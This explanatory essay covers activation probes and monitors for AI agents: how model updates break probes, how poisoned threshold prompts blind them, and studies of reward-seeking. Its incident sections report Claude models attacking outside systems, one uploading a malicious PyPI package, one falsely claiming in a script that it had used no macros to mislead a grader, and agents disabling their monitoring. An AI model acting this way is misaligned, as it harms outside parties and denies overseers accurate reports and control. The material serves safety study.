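An agent's harness could combine the two by running an asynchronous probe while the model writes a command, then waiting for the probe's result before executing anything irreversible. The probe's queue would have to discard nothing, or the result might not cover the command's own tokens.

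Developers also have to decide what happens when an inline probe crashes or exceeds its time limit. Undercurrent can fail open, which lets the model continue, or fail closed, which ends the reply. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output is worse than a truncated reply. For example, a monitor that checks `rm -rf` commands should fail closed.

By default, Undercurrent removes the probe's time limit after five consecutive failures and reports the change. Without a limit, the fallback chosen for timeouts no longer applies, so someone has to respond to the report.

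Some failures produce no error message. In certain models, vLLM splits a layer's output into two parts, and a simple program would read only one of them, so the probe would compute its score from the wrong numbers. Undercurrent adds the parts together and does not run if it finds an unfamiliar format. Khatri warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

### What a model update does to a probe

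Updating the model can also leave a probe producing plausible but wrong scores. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (June 2026) tested this on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then left the probes unchanged and measured their AUROC after twelve kinds of update.

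Some updates used quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
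| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also varied by subject. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe from unsafe requests. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning had changed how the models handle personal information.

Duan could partly predict the damage from facts available before testing the updated model, such as the kind of update and the geometry of the original activations. For a kind of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unfamiliar model, the predictor was hardly better than the table (0.67 versus 0.64). These predictions can help people decide which probes to check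 first, but they don't justify skipping any.

To repair the probes, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map $A$ from the new activations $\phi'$ to the old ones. The original probe $h$ is then applied to the mapped activations, giving $h(A\phi')$. This realignment repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test. A case counted as repaired if the probe recovered half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the personal-information probes returned to almost exactly their original level. In most cases, the information had moved within the activations instead of disappearing.

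Longer training may change more than that. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at each stage recovered only about half of that loss, for a final score of 0.792.

### An unchanged AUROC can hide a broken threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that a model update can sharply raise a probe's false alarm rate with little change in AUROC. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the same threshold. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Under Duan's criteria, none of their 18 main tests counted as stale.

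If a model update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but more harmless prompts exceed a fixed threshold. For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it.

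False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, where most of the updates turned a base model into a chat model. They did so in only two of the nine tests in the second group, which mostly covered updates to existing chat models, but the two groups also used different input formats. In one test, which updated Mistral 7B Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms almost disappeared, but detection of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%.

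The repair is simple if the developer has kept the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold. Running them through the new model and setting a new threshold brought false alarms back to about 1%. After realignment alone, the false-alarm rate was still more than 1.5 times too high or too low in all 27 tests with one fitting method and in 13 of 27 with another. Duan's repair therefore also needs a new threshold.

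The stored prompts need protection too. With 1,000 of them and a 1% limit, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold to the level of those prompts' scores. After this attack in Shire and Kim's tests, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Retraining in place of learning

Human error monitoring adapts as a skill develops. In Holroyd and Coles's experiments, the error signal shifted from the feedback to the key press as people learned the task. A frozen probe doesn't adapt this way, so developers have to test and retrain it after each model update and whenever the agent starts to receive new kinds of tasks.

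Developers can reset the threshold using only error-free cases, but they need labelled errors to check whether the monitor still detects them. A misuse probe's old labels remain usable after a model update, because a harmful request is still harmful when a different model receives it. An error monitor's labels describe what one model did. The updated model may solve problems the old one got wrong and fail in new ways, so developers need to collect and label new runs. Maintaining an error monitor will therefore probably take more work than the studies of misuse probes suggest. Developers can use a text verifier in the meantime because it doesn't read activations, although the new model's writing may also differ from the verifier's training examples.

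Failed tests, reversed actions and users' complaints can supply some of the new labels. These sources miss errors that nobody noticed, so developers also have to review a random sample of runs that raised no alarm.

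## Whose idea of an error does the monitor apply?

Someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can label examples for a monitor. If the agent is pursuing something its overseers don't want, that decision shouldn't be based on the agent's own goal. A monitor inside the agent can apply the overseers' standard instead, but it needs examples of rare misconduct, and the agent must not be able to change the standard.

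### Why an agent's own error signal isn't enough

A person's error signal compares an action with that person's own goal, as Fu and colleagues describe. For an agent under oversight, this leads to a problem in three steps:

1. An error signal of this kind can register only departures from the agent's own goal, meaning the outcome that its plan and actions aim at.
2. If the overseers' goal is different, an action can damage it without registering as an error.
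3. A more capable agent makes fewer errors by its own standard, so the monitor raises fewer alarms as the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Such a monitor could even do harm. If an agent tries to break into a network it has no right to enter, the monitor raises an alarm when the attempt fails, and the agent can use the alarm as a cue to try again.

The argument is weak when the two goals are the same, as they are in most ordinary work. Its practical importance depends on the kind of error, as three cases involving Claude models show.

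The incident closest to a slip happened in a hacking exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of this and three other incidents, the model realised that it could no longer reach the target and tried eight times to abandon the task. The model could detect this error by its own standard because the error obstructed its goal. But a misconfiguration kept the exercise running, and the model went on to break into a stranger's computer without ever questioning whether it had permission.

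In a similar exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It assumed that the real company was part of the exercise and attacked it, downloading user records and deleting an account. Here too the goals largely agreed, since the secret wasn't on the real company's system. A monitor using the agent's own goal could have caught the error, but only if it had the information that the company wasn't part of the exercise.

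In the third case, Claude Mythos Preview violated an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Neither action was an error by the standard of finishing the task.

### Using the overseers' labels

A probe learns what counts as an error from its training labels, which people outside the agent can supply. If they label every attack on an outside company as an error, the probe can learn to flag such attacks even when the attacks serve the agent's plan. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used to find false claims in Gemma's answers, for example, were trained on labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

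This answers the argument in principle, because the overseers' goal replaces the agent's in the comparison. But it requires enough labelled examples of both acceptable and unacceptable actions.

Examples of serious misconduct are hard to find. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity. Milder examples are rare too. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. A developer who labelled episodes at random would have to read about 400,000 to find 100 examples.

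Developers can stage the behaviour instead. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. That would give a developer plenty of examples, but in all the harmful runs the models appeared to believe that at least part of the situation was fake. A probe trained on these runs might learn to detect harm when the model thinks its setting is fake, but miss the same harm when the model thinks the setting is real.

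The agent also must not be able to change or bypass the standard, and a rule in the conversation is too easy to override. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were part of its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest text, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. A trained probe's weights don't depend on how recently somebody stated the rule, but the agent may have access to the software that runs the probe. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring.

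### Turning activations into text

Overseers can't label behaviour they haven't thought of. A monitor that describes activations in words could help, because people can read the descriptions without first choosing what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a method, developed at Anthropic.

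The method uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one list of activations $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activations, producing an estimate $\hat{h}(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

The verbalizer therefore gets more reward when the reconstructor can recover more of the activations from its description. Nobody has to label what the activations mean. But this objective alone could produce meaningless text that only the reconstructor can use, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of the text that produced the activations.

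The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activations gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, this fraction is 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that the engineer was having an affair. The model chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But a description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

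Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for this suspicion more widely. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a separate model flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

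The model correctly suspected that it was being tested, so no comparison with its own goals would reveal an error. Its activations provide evidence of the suspicion, but the overseers decide that this evidence matters, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

The macro violation was also found this way. The descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader and saw the false statement in its script as a way to mislead the grader. Neither thought appeared in the model's written text.

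These readings are better for deciding what to investigate than for triggering an alarm. The descriptions often contain false details about the text, though claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. There is also no independent record of what the model believed to check them against. In the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long. So a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

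### Which monitor could have objected?

The incident with Claude Mythos 5 is a harder test because the model had an explanation for everything it did. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. To reach its target, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. Throughout its reasoning, the model described the internet as a simulation.

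Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, partly because the model appeared to believe what it wrote. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the model's reading of the evidence had been biased towards continuing the task.

Self-monitoring in the same conversation would have given the least protection when it mattered most. Researchers paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers soon after it committed to the upload, but in almost none by the time it published the package. When it did admit some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

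When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result by itself, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison overstates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies about this directly, while the original model had to bring it up unprompted. But the original model had called the evidence simulated in 72% of its actions, so its conversation had evidently affected its judgment.

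Passing a fresh copy's doubts back to the agent might not have been enough, in which case the monitor would have needed the power to block the upload. In replays from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs of a real internet led it to say that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped the planned upload, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

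Anthropic also ran several of its text monitors and classifiers on the recorded incidents. In one incident, an unreleased research model lost access to its target, decided that the real internet was a replica and broke into neighbouring systems. The table shows the share of actions or turns that each monitor flagged or blocked, where Anthropic reports it.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
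|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the run, including the agent's reasoning | About 1% | Flagged | About 50% |
| The same review without the reasoning | About 50% | Probably missed | – |
| Check before each action | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Classifiers for hacking, actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The Mythos 5 result shows that an agent can undermine a monitor without trying to. Its reasoning led the reviewing model to judge the activity harmless. Removing the reasoning won't always help, though, because the review caught the research model only after that model had written about the harm. A system could run the review with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, but this would produce more false alarms.

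The hacking classifiers worked on all three because they apply a simpler standard and flag nearly any attack. They also flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, when the models were doing what the exercise required. This is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such exercises. The check before each action had instructions to allow intended exercise activity, which may be why it blocked so little of the research model's attack.

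A monitor that read activations might have helped with Mythos 5, but the evidence is weak. The model called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. The descriptions for 44 of these (19%) contained a signal that the surroundings were real. The descriptions can be false, so Anthropic treats this as suggestive at most.

A detector for real surroundings would not have helped with Opus 4.7. When asked, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission. When researchers added a registration record showing an established business, the model still acted against the company's system in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than changing anything, and a direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. A more useful monitor would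 have checked whether anyone had authorised the attack. The model conceded that nobody had every time researchers pressed it on this point.

None of the prompts in the four incidents listed which systems the models could attack, so even a perfect monitor would have relied on a guess about which were off limits. A network-enforced list of permitted addresses would have stopped all of the attacks on outsiders without reading activations.

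### When the score becomes a reward

So far, the monitor has only observed the agent or blocked its actions. Developers can also use its score as a reward in training, which changes the agent itself. The model improves if the scores are accurate, but if the monitor also scores bad behaviour highly, training rewards that behaviour too, and the model can learn to get high scores without behaving well.

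Using probes to reward a model can work, though. When Prasad and colleagues used them to reward Gemma for correcting false claims, a correction also had to be readable and on topic to earn a reward. Vague corrections might satisfy a probe for false claims, but these extra conditions reduce the reward for writing them. The trained model kept its performance on standard benchmarks.

Training accounts for at most about half of the complete system's 58% reduction in false claims. The original Gemma already made roughly 31% fewer with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted into its answers. Still, the training result shows that a probe's score can be a useful reward when its labels come from an independent source.

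After such training, developers need to know whether the probe still measures what it did before. *Drop the Act* (2026) reports a check of this for a probe used in training to discourage models from writing out more reasoning after they had settled on an answer. The researchers kept the probe unchanged and compared its scores with labels from a separate test, which forces the model to answer early. On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced less of this empty reasoning after training, and the probe's AUROC remained 1.000 throughout. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour had changed and not just the probe's scores. However, it covers one narrow behaviour, and the check was possible only because the researchers had a second way to measure that behaviour.

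### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn a more general strategy from its rewards, which is to find out what the grader scores highly and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and counts as a grader any process that scores the model's behaviour, including a monitor used after release. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that shares the developers' aims, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

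To separate them, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap for a behaviour $f$ as

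$$\text{Gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader rewards } f) - P(f \mid \text{grader rewards the opposite})$$

In both cases, the other authority prefers the opposite of what the grader rewards. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed its developers would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version from the same training run of OpenAI's o3. They gave both versions a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

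| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Someone who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had improved it.

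The change seems specific to graders. Across 14 programming evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed relatively little. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify a log to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested their method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. This version's average gap on a neutral choice of programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

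These o3 versions had not been through safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. The strength of the trend varied between tests. Both versions of the documents made the early model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

These results mean that an agent can learn an error monitor's standard without adopting its overseers' goal. It would then behave well where it expects to be monitored, and its behavior could change if the monitoring did. Anthropic found a related pattern in Mythos 5's training. In 42% of the episodes in which the model argued its way around a constraint, it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

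Højmark and colleagues point out that more training against the misconduct that overseers catch may only update the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. Activations could reveal some of the model's reasoning about rewards when its text doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a note in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and shifted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often, so the description had captured something that influenced its choice. A developer who rewarded the model for avoiding such descriptions would turn this monitor into another grader, and would need a different check to find out whether the model's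 aims had changed.
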